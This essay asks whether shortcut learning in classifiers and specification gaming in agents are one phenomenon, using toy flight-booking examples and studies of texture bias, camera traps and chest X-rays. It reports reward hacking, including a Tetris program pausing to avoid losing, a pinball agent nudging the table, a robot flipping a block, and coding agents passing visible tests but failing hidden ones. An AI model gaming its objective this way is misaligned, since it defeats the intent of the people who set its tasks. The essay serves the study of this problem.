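# Whether shortcut learning and specification gaming are one phenomenon

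## Two kinds of failure and two explanations

In both shortcut learning and specification gaming, a machine-learning system scores well without doing what its designers intended. An image classifier may learn to recognize cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach. An agent playing a boat-racing game may circle a lagoon collecting points and never finish the race its designers wanted it to win.

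Researchers disagree about whether these are the same failure. On one view, both systems found an easier way to a high score than the intended one, and a single account will explain both. On another, the causes differ, because the boat racer's designers rewarded the wrong thing, while the classifier's labels were all correct but happened to fit a rule about grass as well as a rule about cows. A more sceptical view is that nobody can clearly separate these two causes.

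### How a system learns from a score

Machine-learning engineers train a system instead of writing out the rule it will follow. They set up a program with many adjustable numbers, choose a training objective (the score that training optimizes), and let an algorithm called the optimizer adjust the numbers until the score is good. For an image classifier, the score measures how closely the program's answers match the labels people gave the pictures.

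The training distribution is defined by the source of the pictures and the conditions under which they were collected. Developers usually set aside a random part of the collection as a test set. Testing on it can expose a program that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a pattern running through the whole collection, such as grass behind nearly every cow, because the test pictures contain the pattern too. To detect that, developers need out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source or was collected under different conditions.

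Agents that play games, and others like them, mostly learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numbers, called rewards, that depend on what happens. Its policy is the rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, and training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that receives positive reward for getting a mug into the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

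Designers often find it hard to score what they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in that matches the real aim in some situations but not in others. In the dungeon game NetHack, the real aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Agents manage this so rarely that a reward for it alone would give them nothing to learn from. Developers therefore tend to reward the in-game score, which rises whenever an agent kills a monster or collects gold. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

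Even a good score may not single out one rule, because several rules can fit the data equally well. Which one a model learns then depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever in the architecture, data and optimizer makes it favour one rule over another that fits just as well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on either shape or position would have solved the task, so the images could not show which rule was intended. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when shape and position were no longer linked. A convolutional network would not have learned the position rule, because its design makes position hard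 to use.

### What the two names cover

A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change in ways that wouldn't break the intended rule. Telling stars from moons by their position is an example. The definition depends on human judgement about which rule is intended, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature.

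Specification gaming means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. This definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind essay that drew on about sixty examples. Many researchers use "reward hacking" to mean the same thing, but its meaning varies. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term only for exploits of a reward or measurement mechanism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as finding "unintended shortcuts" that score well, which brings in the word "shortcut" from the image-recognition literature.

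Neither definition mentions a cause. Shortcut learning is defined by what happens when conditions change and specification gaming by a gap between score and outcome, so a single failure can easily satisfy both definitions. Comparing the scores during training is a more useful way to judge whether the two are one phenomenon than relying on their names.

### A misspecified objective and an underdetermined generalization

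Let *s* be the scoring function, *f* the intended rule and *g* an unwanted rule that the system might learn instead. A toy example from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, is small enough to work through by hand. An assistant has to book flights for a user, Alice, and learns from lists of flights on which she has already made her choice. Alice dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. She picks the flight with the highest value of

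−(price) − 5 × (number of stops) − 3 (if it flies at night),

and this is *f*. Two lists serve for training. The two new lists below, and the price-based score, are additions to the original example.

Suppose the developers decide that a good assistant saves money. Let *s* be the negative of the booked flight's price, and let *g* be the rule "book the cheapest flight".

| Flights on offer (price, stops, time) | *f* books | *g* books | *s* for *f* | *s* for *g* |
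|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 7 non-stop night; 4 one-stop night; 8 one-stop day | 7 | 4 | −7 | −4 |
| Training: 8 non-stop night; 5 one-stop night; 7 one-stop day | 8 | 5 | −8 | −5 |
| New: 5 non-stop day; 9 non-stop night | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| New: 4 non-stop night; 5 non-stop day | 5 | 4 | −5 | −4 |

This is a misspecified objective. On the training lists, *g* scores −9 in total and *f* scores −15, although *g* is already booking flights that Alice does not want. An optimizer that arrives at *g* has worked correctly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. Here price ranks the one-stop flight at 4 above the non-stop flight at 7, but Alice prefers the non-stop flight. The paper's condition covers every possible output, but only ranking errors on situations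 met in training help explain what a system learned, because the optimizer never used the score anywhere else.

Now suppose the developers score the assistant correctly, giving it 1 point when it books the flight Alice would have chosen and 0 otherwise. This time, let *g* be a rule that penalises stops, as Alice does, but reverses her preferences on price and time of day. It picks the flight with the highest value of (price) − 5 × (number of stops) + 2 (if at night), so it favours expensive night flights.

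| Same four lists | *f* books | *g* books | *s* for *f* | *s* for *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Training 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| New 1 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| New 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

This is underdetermined generalization. Both training lists contained exactly one non-stop flight, and Alice took it each time, so her dislike of stops is enough to explain both choices. The rules *f* and *g* do equally well in training and differ only on new lists. Which rule the assistant learns depends on inductive bias and, as Shah and colleagues add, on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts. They call the result goal misgeneralization when a system in this position stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Alignment researchers often call the two problems outer and inner alignment.

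Both explanations can apply to the same system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) allows that developers may specify a system's goal imperfectly and that the system may also generalize badly from that specification.

### The score question and the repair question

Two questions help to classify a real case. The score question is whether the unwanted behaviour scored higher than the intended one in the training situations, or whether the two tied. The repair question is whether the failure goes away when the feedback is changed or when the range of training situations is changed.

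In the flight example, the two failures need different repairs. With the price-based score, extra training lists don't help, because no rule can outscore the cheapest-flight rule on any list. The developers have to change *s*. With the correct score, the feedback needs no correction, but adding the first new list to the training data breaks the tie, because *f* now gets three out of three and *g* gets two. However, a rule that weighs price and stops as Alice does, but ignores the time of day, also gets those three lists right and then fails on the fourth. Shah and colleagues regard this as the core difficulty with more varied training data, since developers would have to anticipate every kind of variety that will matter later.

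Real cases are harder to classify. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block over instead. If the blocks are equally tall, flipping earns about as much reward as stacking. That feedback is wrong, because anyone watching the training could see that the red block was not on the blue one. Equal reward is evidence of underdetermined generalization only where the unwanted rule also behaved acceptably in training.

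The repair question has a similar complication. Dharna and colleagues sort their agent failures into exploits of the reward and exploits of the environment. The usual remedy for the first is to revise what the agent earns points for, and for the second it is to fix a bug or enforce a rule the designers left unstated. A bug fix changes the training situations but not the reward function, yet Krakovna and colleagues would still count the original task as misspecified, because for them the specification includes the training environment. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between their two categories fuzzy.

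The questions can also lead to a different classification than a failure's usual name suggests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents build thirty pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see a suite of tests that checked each feature separately. A second, hidden suite used the same features in combination, as the written specification required, and the researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their results differed on the hidden ones. If the visible tests stand in for the training objective, unsound software tied or nearly tied with sound software on that objective rather than outscoring it, which is the pattern in the second flight table.

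### What depends on the answer

Most immediately, the explanation a team accepts determines which fix it tries. A team that blames narrow training data when the objective is misspecified will collect more data and see the same behaviour return, probably in a more polished form. A team that makes the opposite mistake will keep adjusting a reward that didn't cause the problem.

The answer also bears on whether the problem will grow or shrink as systems become more capable. If the objective is misspecified, greater capability should make the problem worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, leaving the weaker system closer to what its designers intended. Early evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also suggests that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviours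 that the feedback mistakenly rewards.

The expected effect of greater capability is less clear under underdetermined generalization. Capability alone does not determine which of several rules a model learns when all of them fit the training data equally well. But larger models with broader training may have an inductive bias closer to human expectations (an assistant trained on plenty of information about travellers is unlikely to infer that Alice enjoys paying more). Shah and colleagues note that greater scale often improves robustness. In the coding experiments of Zhao and colleagues, stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests, although even the strongest still had a gap. Geirhos and colleagues are more doubtful about scaling data alone, because very large datasets still contain systematic regularities that a shortcut can use.

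Lessons from image classifiers may not all carry over to agents. Researchers in image recognition have spent years developing ways to vary training data and out-of-distribution tests, which Geirhos and colleagues want to become standard. These methods are useful when a model has learned a rule that looks faultless in training. They help much less when an agent visibly misbehaves on the level where it trained, because no new test is needed to expose the failure and adding levels with the same scoring may not remove the exploit. If the two failures share a cause, however, the work on classifiers already provides remedies for agents, and Geirhos and colleagues do count reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning.

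## The proposal that one cause lies behind them

Deep neural networks, the many-layered programs behind modern image and language software, fail in ways that have no obvious connection. A network might miss a familiar object on a new background, produce a plausible caption without using the picture, or make more errors on the faces of minority groups. In April 2020, Geirhos and colleagues argued that many of these failures are symptoms of one problem, which is that networks learn rules that pass the usual tests but break elsewhere. They compared the failures to the tides, the planets' orbits and falling objects, which had looked like separate facts before Newton's law of gravitation.

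### Four nested sets of rules

The argument starts from nested sets of decision rules, defined by the tests the rules pass. The largest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones. The next contains the rules that solve the training data, and the one inside that contains the rules that also pass a like-for-like test, on examples drawn at random from the same collection. The innermost set contains the intended rule, which keeps working when conditions change. A shortcut is a rule that passes the like-for-like test but falls outside the innermost set.

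The star-and-moon experiment has a rule for every level. The memorising rule in this table is an addition to the original example.

| Rule | Training images | Like-for-like test | Changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise each training image | passes | fails | fails |
| Count the white pixels (moons are smaller) | passes | passes | fails if sizes vary |
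| Look at the position | passes | passes | fails if positions vary |
| Look at the shape | passes | passes | passes |

The network did well on the like-for-like test, but any of the last three rules would have scored equally well, and only the changed images showed that it was using position. *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the argument that three of the researchers wrote for The Gradient, stresses that nobody had reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

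### Opportunity and least effort

Geirhos and colleagues name two sources of shortcuts, one of which is "shortcut opportunities" in the data. Many of these come from nature rather than careless data collection, since grazing cows do stand on grass.

The other source is discriminative learning, which means learning to tell categories apart without learning what members of each category look like. The network can use any feature that separates the categories and ignore everything else. In extreme cases the decision depends on a single pixel. The researchers mention a parallel in animals. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable signal does too.

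To explain why a network takes one opportunity and not another, they borrow the "principle of least effort" from linguistics, where it describes speakers' habit of saving themselves work, for instance by saying "plane" instead of "airplane". What counts as little effort for a speaker depends partly on the anatomy of the speech organs and on the languages the speaker already knows. For a network, they argue, it depends on four things that together make up its inductive bias:

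- The architecture matters because some designs make certain features, such as position, hard to use.
- The training data determine which shortcuts are available, and developers can alter the data to block a particular one.
- The loss function, which is the training objective, matters because the usual one for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.
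- The optimizer matters because the standard methods favour simple functions.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution". This is hard to test without a separate measure of ease, because otherwise whatever a network has learned will count as easy. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) made ease measurable by distinguishing a feature's availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input, from its predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the training labels. They varied both properties in artificial datasets with two features and found that models relied too heavily on the shortcut, which they define as the more available but less predictive feature.

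That finding raises the possibility that a network will rely on a less predictive feature because it is easy to extract, even though a rule based only on that feature would score worse in training than the intended rule. However, a feature's predictiveness and its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it, are not fully independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which uses a mathematical tool called the neural tangent kernel to analyse how networks train, reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the correct answer rose.

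### From photographs to Tetris

The claims about particular fields are more cautious than the comparison with Newton suggests. Adversarial examples are images with changes too small for people to see that still change a network's answer. Geirhos and colleagues write that these can "at least partly" be interpreted as a consequence of shortcut learning. The Gradient article omits this qualification and lists adversarial examples among the "instances of the same underlying phenomenon". In language processing, Geirhos and colleagues give the example of BERT, a model that did better than chance at picking the correct line of argument by detecting the word "not".

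They attribute some, but not all, unfair decisions by algorithms to shortcuts. Their example is a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past human decisions and came to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. But if the past decisions favoured men, a rule that favoured men would have matched the labels better than a fair rule, rather than equally well.

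One paragraph covers reinforcement learning. Its first example is an algorithm that paused Tetris to avoid losing. According to the paragraph, reward functions often contain unexpected shortcuts, which make reward hacking possible and show how hard it is to design a "shortcut-free reward function". Shortcut learning is also its explanation for why robots that learn in simulation perform worse in the real world. Varying the colours, sizes, textures and lighting in the simulation helps a lot with this second problem.

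The paragraph does not separate the two problems, although they need different fixes. Varying the lighting during training helps a robot whose reward was sound but whose training environment was too uniform, while varying the colours of the Tetris blocks would not fix an objective that favours pausing the game.

The Tetris case involves both problems. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013), a paper written for a joke conference, describes the working program behind it. The program took a short recording of a person playing a Nintendo game and looked for places in the console's memory where the numbers tended to rise, on the assumption that winning always makes some number go up. It then searched for button presses that would make those numbers rise further. Murphy did not write a reward function or train a policy.

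In Tetris, the program completed no lines and paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it. It also paused when in trouble in *Bubble Bobble*, where Murphy suggests that pausing probably registered as modest progress because the number tracking the position in the music kept rising. The recording was compatible with many measures of winning, and some of the objectives inferred for Tetris appear to have included simple frame counters. The program's measure of winning was therefore both an underdetermined generalization from a sound example and a misspecified objective for the search that followed.

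### A student who memorises and a student who copies

DeepMind's essay on specification gaming, by Krakovna and colleagues, appeared in the same month and used some of the same language, describing an agent that finds "a shortcut to getting lots of reward". The collections of examples also overlapped. Krakovna's earlier list, described in Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018), included simulated creatures that evolved to be very tall and gained speed by falling over, but also two classifiers. One was supposed to recognise poisonous mushrooms but had learned the alternating order in which it received poisonous and edible ones. The other judged skin lesions more likely to be cancerous if there was a ruler in the photograph.

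The two groups assign blame differently. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification "rather than any flaw in the RL [reinforcement learning] algorithm". They add that an exploit is even a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because the agent has found a new way to meet its objective. Geirhos and colleagues put more of the blame on the learner, since a different architecture or loss function might have avoided the shortcut on the same data.

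Both groups illustrate their point with a student. In the DeepMind essay, a student copies a classmate's homework and gets the right answers without learning the material. Geirhos and colleagues describe an exam on Hannibal. Alice, who has spent weeks immersed in the subject, is stuck on a multiple-choice question about how many elephants he had. Bob, who memorized the chapter the night before, is doing very well.

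Both students would fail if conditions changed, Bob in an essay exam and the copier in a room alone, so both have learned a shortcut by the usual definition. But during the graded work, Bob answers the questions himself and breaks no rule, while the copier does something the teacher would forbid. The teacher could discover the copying by watching, without setting a new test. In this respect Bob is like the star-and-moon network, and the copier is like an agent exploiting its reward.

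Bob, who is meant to illustrate shortcut learning, illustrates a misspecified objective at least as well. He outscores Alice, and Geirhos and colleagues cite research showing that such surface learning helps on typical multiple-choice exams. They add that Bob is unlikely to change his approach while his grades stay good. The remedy they report from education research is to set essay questions, which changes what earns marks.

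In their other biological example, two strategies tied for reward. Rats in a maze seemed to distinguish subtle shades of colour, which was surprising given their poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the paint. As long as each colour had its own odour, following either one earned the same reward, and the apparent skill disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell. The story rests on a personal communication from the early 1990s, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

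### Agents that misbehave where they trained

Sorting rules by how they perform on changed data works less well for an agent that misbehaves in its own training environment. Dharna and colleagues imagine a household robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter, and which might put things in the wrong cabinets or under tables. Its owner can discover the problem at home. The robot might well fail in a house with no cabinets, and its rule would then count as a shortcut, but the owner is complaining about how it tidies the original house.

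The nesting also fails when the intended rule does not solve the training data, because it places that rule among the ones that do. Suppose a robot can hide things faster than it can tidy them away, so tidying properly always leaves more clutter in view. If solving the task means scoring close to the maximum, proper tidying is not a solution, and the intended rule lies outside the set. The same is true of Alice's own rule when developers score the flight assistant on price alone.

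Least effort helps explain which rule a network learns when several rules score equally well, or when an easy rule scores slightly worse than a hard one. It explains less when an exploit scores higher than the intended behaviour, because the objective already favours the exploit. Ease still affects whether the agent finds the exploit, and Krakovna and colleagues note that flipping the red block was easier than stacking it. But they also expect strong algorithms to find intricate exploits that weaker ones miss, which a preference for easy solutions would not predict.

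An earlier comparison shows how easily the two kinds of test can be mixed. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier and a game-playing agent with the same tool, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced a decision. The classifier recognised horses largely by a source tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures, and adding the tag to a photograph of a car changed the answer to "horse". The agent played a pinball video game without using the flippers, instead nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over a high-scoring switch.

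Lapuschkin and colleagues say that humans would consider both the horse classifier's and the pinball agent's behaviour cheating. They add that such behaviour may not hold up in a real-world environment, or when it is also judged by other criteria, such as social norms. To expose the horse classifier, the conditions have to change, because its answers on the original pictures were mostly right. The pinball agent would also fail under changed conditions, since a real table would tilt, but someone whose criteria included using the flippers could object to its play even in the original game.

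*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar division among ordinary predictors, so the division doesn't simply separate classifiers from agents. In a "structural failure", the intended rule cannot achieve the best training score. The paper's example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so a classifier might have needed the ink to predict their labels as well as possible. The unwanted rule could then score best even if every label were correct.

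In an underspecified failure, by contrast, many rules score about equally well and training returns an arbitrary one. D'Amour and colleagues connect the shortcut learning of Geirhos and colleagues with this kind of failure. To detect it, they trained the same system repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random numbers used to start training. The resulting models did equally well on tests that resembled the training data but often differed widely on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. A structural failure should instead recur in every run. Recurrence alone doesn't prove that a failure is structural, though, because a strong inductive bias could also lead every run to the same rule when others score equally well.

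Some attempts at unification have therefore been narrower. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes underspecification as a concept that could unite shortcut learning, distribution shifts and adversarial robustness, but does not include reward hacking among them.

### The gap between a measure and an ability

Defenders of a single cause can accept these differences and still argue that every case involves a gap between a measure and what it was supposed to measure. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a dataset is useful only while it remains a good proxy for the ability its users care about. The Gradient article traces shortcut learning to a discrepancy between how people perceive a task and what the task "actually incentivises models to learn", which applies to the tidying robot as well as to the star-and-moon network. People usually cannot write down the intended rule for a complex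 problem, so they have to convey it through examples. The examples therefore serve much of the purpose for a classifier that a reward function serves for an agent.

The DeepMind essay on specification gaming leads to a similar conclusion. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, so a photograph collection with cows only on grass could be called a misspecified task. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), also from DeepMind, later described specification gaming more narrowly as exploiting a poor choice of reward, and treated goal misgeneralization as a separate, "more subtle mechanism".

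The reply also has support outside machine learning. Schools judged by test scores may teach to the test, which makes the scores a worse measure of educational quality. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) collects similar failures from economics, academia, ecology and machine learning, and asks whether they are only superficially alike or come from one mechanism. Its subtitle describes proxy failure as "an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems".

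Many researchers still treat the failures as one. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review that ranges from medical imaging to finance, calls reliance on spurious features a fundamental issue in how people train, evaluate and deploy AI. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning as names for the same behaviour. The researcher Lilian Weng takes a more moderate position. Deng and Yang (2024) quote her as calling shortcut learning in classification "closely related to reward hacking".

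The reply is convincing as a description but too general to guide a repair. The tidying robot needs a different score, whereas the researchers in the star-and-moon experiment can keep the labels and only need to move the stars.

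## Image classifiers that rely on texture, background or hospital

Moving the stars repairs the star-and-moon network because shape and position fitted its training labels equally well. In photographs and X-rays, however, a texture, a background or the marks of a particular hospital may match the label on most training images but not the rest, and the intended cue may be unreliable too. Three studies from 2018 measured how image classifiers perform when such cues are misleading. The networks they tested are now old, but the results are detailed enough to ask the score question and the repair question, and researchers have since found related weaknesses in much newer models.

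### A cat with the skin of an elephant

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by their shapes, as many researchers had assumed. These networks scan a picture with small filters and combine the results into larger patterns. The test used 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The researchers made them by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another.

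Four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, classified the pictures. All four could correctly classify the original objects and textures on their own. Human volunteers saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose from sixteen categories. Some answers matched neither the shape nor the texture. Among the rest, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

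To test whether the training images were responsible for the reliance on texture, Geirhos and colleagues gave every photograph in ImageNet the style of a randomly chosen painting. The labels stayed the same, but texture no longer helped to predict them. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape over texture 81% of the time. This gives a fairly clear answer to the question of what needed repair, since the researchers changed the training images and left the feedback alone.

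Small details are enough to do well on ImageNet. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its first five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, against 92.9% for the normal ResNet-50. But a network may not need to favour texture to reach the top score. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on both kinds of picture and finished with ordinary photographs, its first guess was right 76.7% of the time, against 76.1% for the normal network. That looks like a tie, although the final round of training may have restored some of the reliance on texture.

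*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of a tie. The researchers started training with blurred, low-contrast, dull-coloured pictures and gradually improved them, imitating the development of human eyesight from birth to the age of 25. One version of this schedule made a ResNet-50 choose shape 70% of the time instead of 34%, and its accuracy on normal pictures rose from 63.0% to 65.0%. A version that favoured shape more strongly reached 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Much of the preference for texture therefore seems to bring no advantage in training, though some of it may.

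### Doubts about the texture test

Several researchers now doubt that the original experiment isolated texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer spread the texture across the background as well as the object, so the texture covered more of the image than the shape did. The human volunteers also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

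Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. When they smoothed away texture, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its normal accuracy, and people kept 98%. When they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the small contours and parts of an object, the network kept only 28% and people kept 76%. These results suggest that the network depended mainly on local shape. With a more modern training recipe, it kept 62% on the shuffled pictures. CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, kept 76%, almost the same as people.

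The scoring has problems too. According to Kim, Lee and colleagues' *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks choose from every ImageNet category, the networks identified the shape in only 4% of the original conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. In pictures where each cue was clearer, the figures were 46% and 63%. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background of the test pictures raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

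The 22.1% figure therefore doesn't measure how much ResNet-50 used texture in ordinary photographs. The criticisms matter less to the question of repair, because researchers could change the network's preference by changing its training pictures, whether it favoured texture or local shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and that training them with help from language shifts them towards shape.

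### Animals in unfamiliar places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image-recognition service three photographs of cows. For the first, taken in a pasture, its labels included "cow" with 99% confidence. For the second, taken by the sea, the top five labels included water and beach but no animal. For the third, the closest label was "mammal".

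Three photographs are weak evidence, so the researchers turned to pictures from twenty sites in the American Southwest, taken by camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. They trained a network to recognise fifteen kinds of animal using pictures taken at ten of the sites on even-numbered days. They then tested it on pictures taken at the same sites on odd-numbered days, and on pictures from nine other sites. The new sites were in the same region and had mostly the same kinds of animal.

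| Pictures | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping away most of the scenery halved the gap in percentage points, which suggests that the background was part of the problem. But errors still more than doubled at new sites. Cropped pictures contain some background, and lighting, camera type and viewing angle also vary from site to site, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap the scenery caused.

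The background could have helped a network in training when the animal was hard to see. A clearly visible bobcat should be enough to settle the label, but many of the animals were blurred, far away or half hidden by a bush. Biologists label such pictures by looking at clearer ones taken a second or so earlier or later, so the label can contain information that the picture lacks. Each site also had its own mix of species, so recognising the site would help a network guess what the dark shape in the corner was, and a network that ignored the site would score worse. This is an inference from how Beery and colleagues collected the data, because they did not compare a network that used the site with one that ignored it. The natural fix would be to add pictures from more sites, without changing how biologists label them.

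Background reliance persists in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) links it to their tendency to report objects that are not there. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, people could easily see an abstract shape hidden in the arrangement of a natural scene. GPT-4o identified the shape in 15% of pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21%, even though the researchers had told both models to look for one. The ResNet-50 whose training began with blurry pictures identified it in 36%.

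With vision-language models, it is less obvious which cue is the unwanted one, because a user can ask about the cow or about the grass. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open-weight models on seven kinds of pictures with conflicting cues. When a written word contradicted the object behind it, models in the Qwen3.5 family chose the object between 29.4% and 96.5% of the time. The researchers examined four models closely and found that they switched almost completely to the word or the object when a prompt asked for it. Prompts worked much less well when one picture partly covered another. When asked for the picture in front or the one behind, the same four models complied between 54% and 76% of the time.

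Some cues appear to resist prompting because little information about them reaches the language part of the model. Gavrikov and colleagues found that several of these cues were hard to recover from the image encoder's output. They had more success adding a few learned inputs to the encoder itself, a third kind of repair that leaves the original labels and training pictures unchanged.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

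The medical study gives the clearest example of an unwanted cue that improves the score, namely the hospital an X-ray came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

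The area under the curve, or AUC, measures the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Much of the 0.931 also came from mixing images from the two sources. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scored 0.861 on the combined set. An image's source was easy to detect, since a similar network trained to identify it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. That network used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but most parts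 of the image would have been enough to identify the source.

Zech and colleagues then varied how useful this cue was. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing the share of cases that came from each source.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
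| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's source predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on. It did about as well on the Indiana images only with the balanced group. The improvement at the training hospitals is firmer evidence than the drop in Indiana, where the estimates are imprecise because only 39 images showed pneumonia.

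This case is the opposite of the star-and-moon experiment in how the rules scored, because a rule that used the source outscored one that only looked for signs of disease. Yet the repair changed the mixture of training images and left every label as it was. The labels were not equally strict across hospitals, however. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and the version for Mount Sinai counted a case as positive even when the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Some of the difference between hospitals may have come from the labels used as feedback rather than from the patients.

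Training at a single hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish ward patients' portable X-rays from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Signs of treatment can also act as shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier network for detecting collapsed lungs that scored 0.940 on images with a chest drain and 0.770 on images without one. A drain is a good sign of a collapsed lung in any hospital, but doctors insert it after diagnosis, so it doesn't help with the patients who most need a diagnosis.

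Recent medical models show similar weaknesses. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a tool that edits X-rays. When it was used to add a single disease to images of healthy chests, every model tested changed its predictions for other diseases too. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested large general-purpose models on tissue slides and found that all of them strongly encoded the medical centre a slide came from. Their mistakes about cancer types could be traced to similar-looking slides from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of twenty such models in which none was fully robust, and *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

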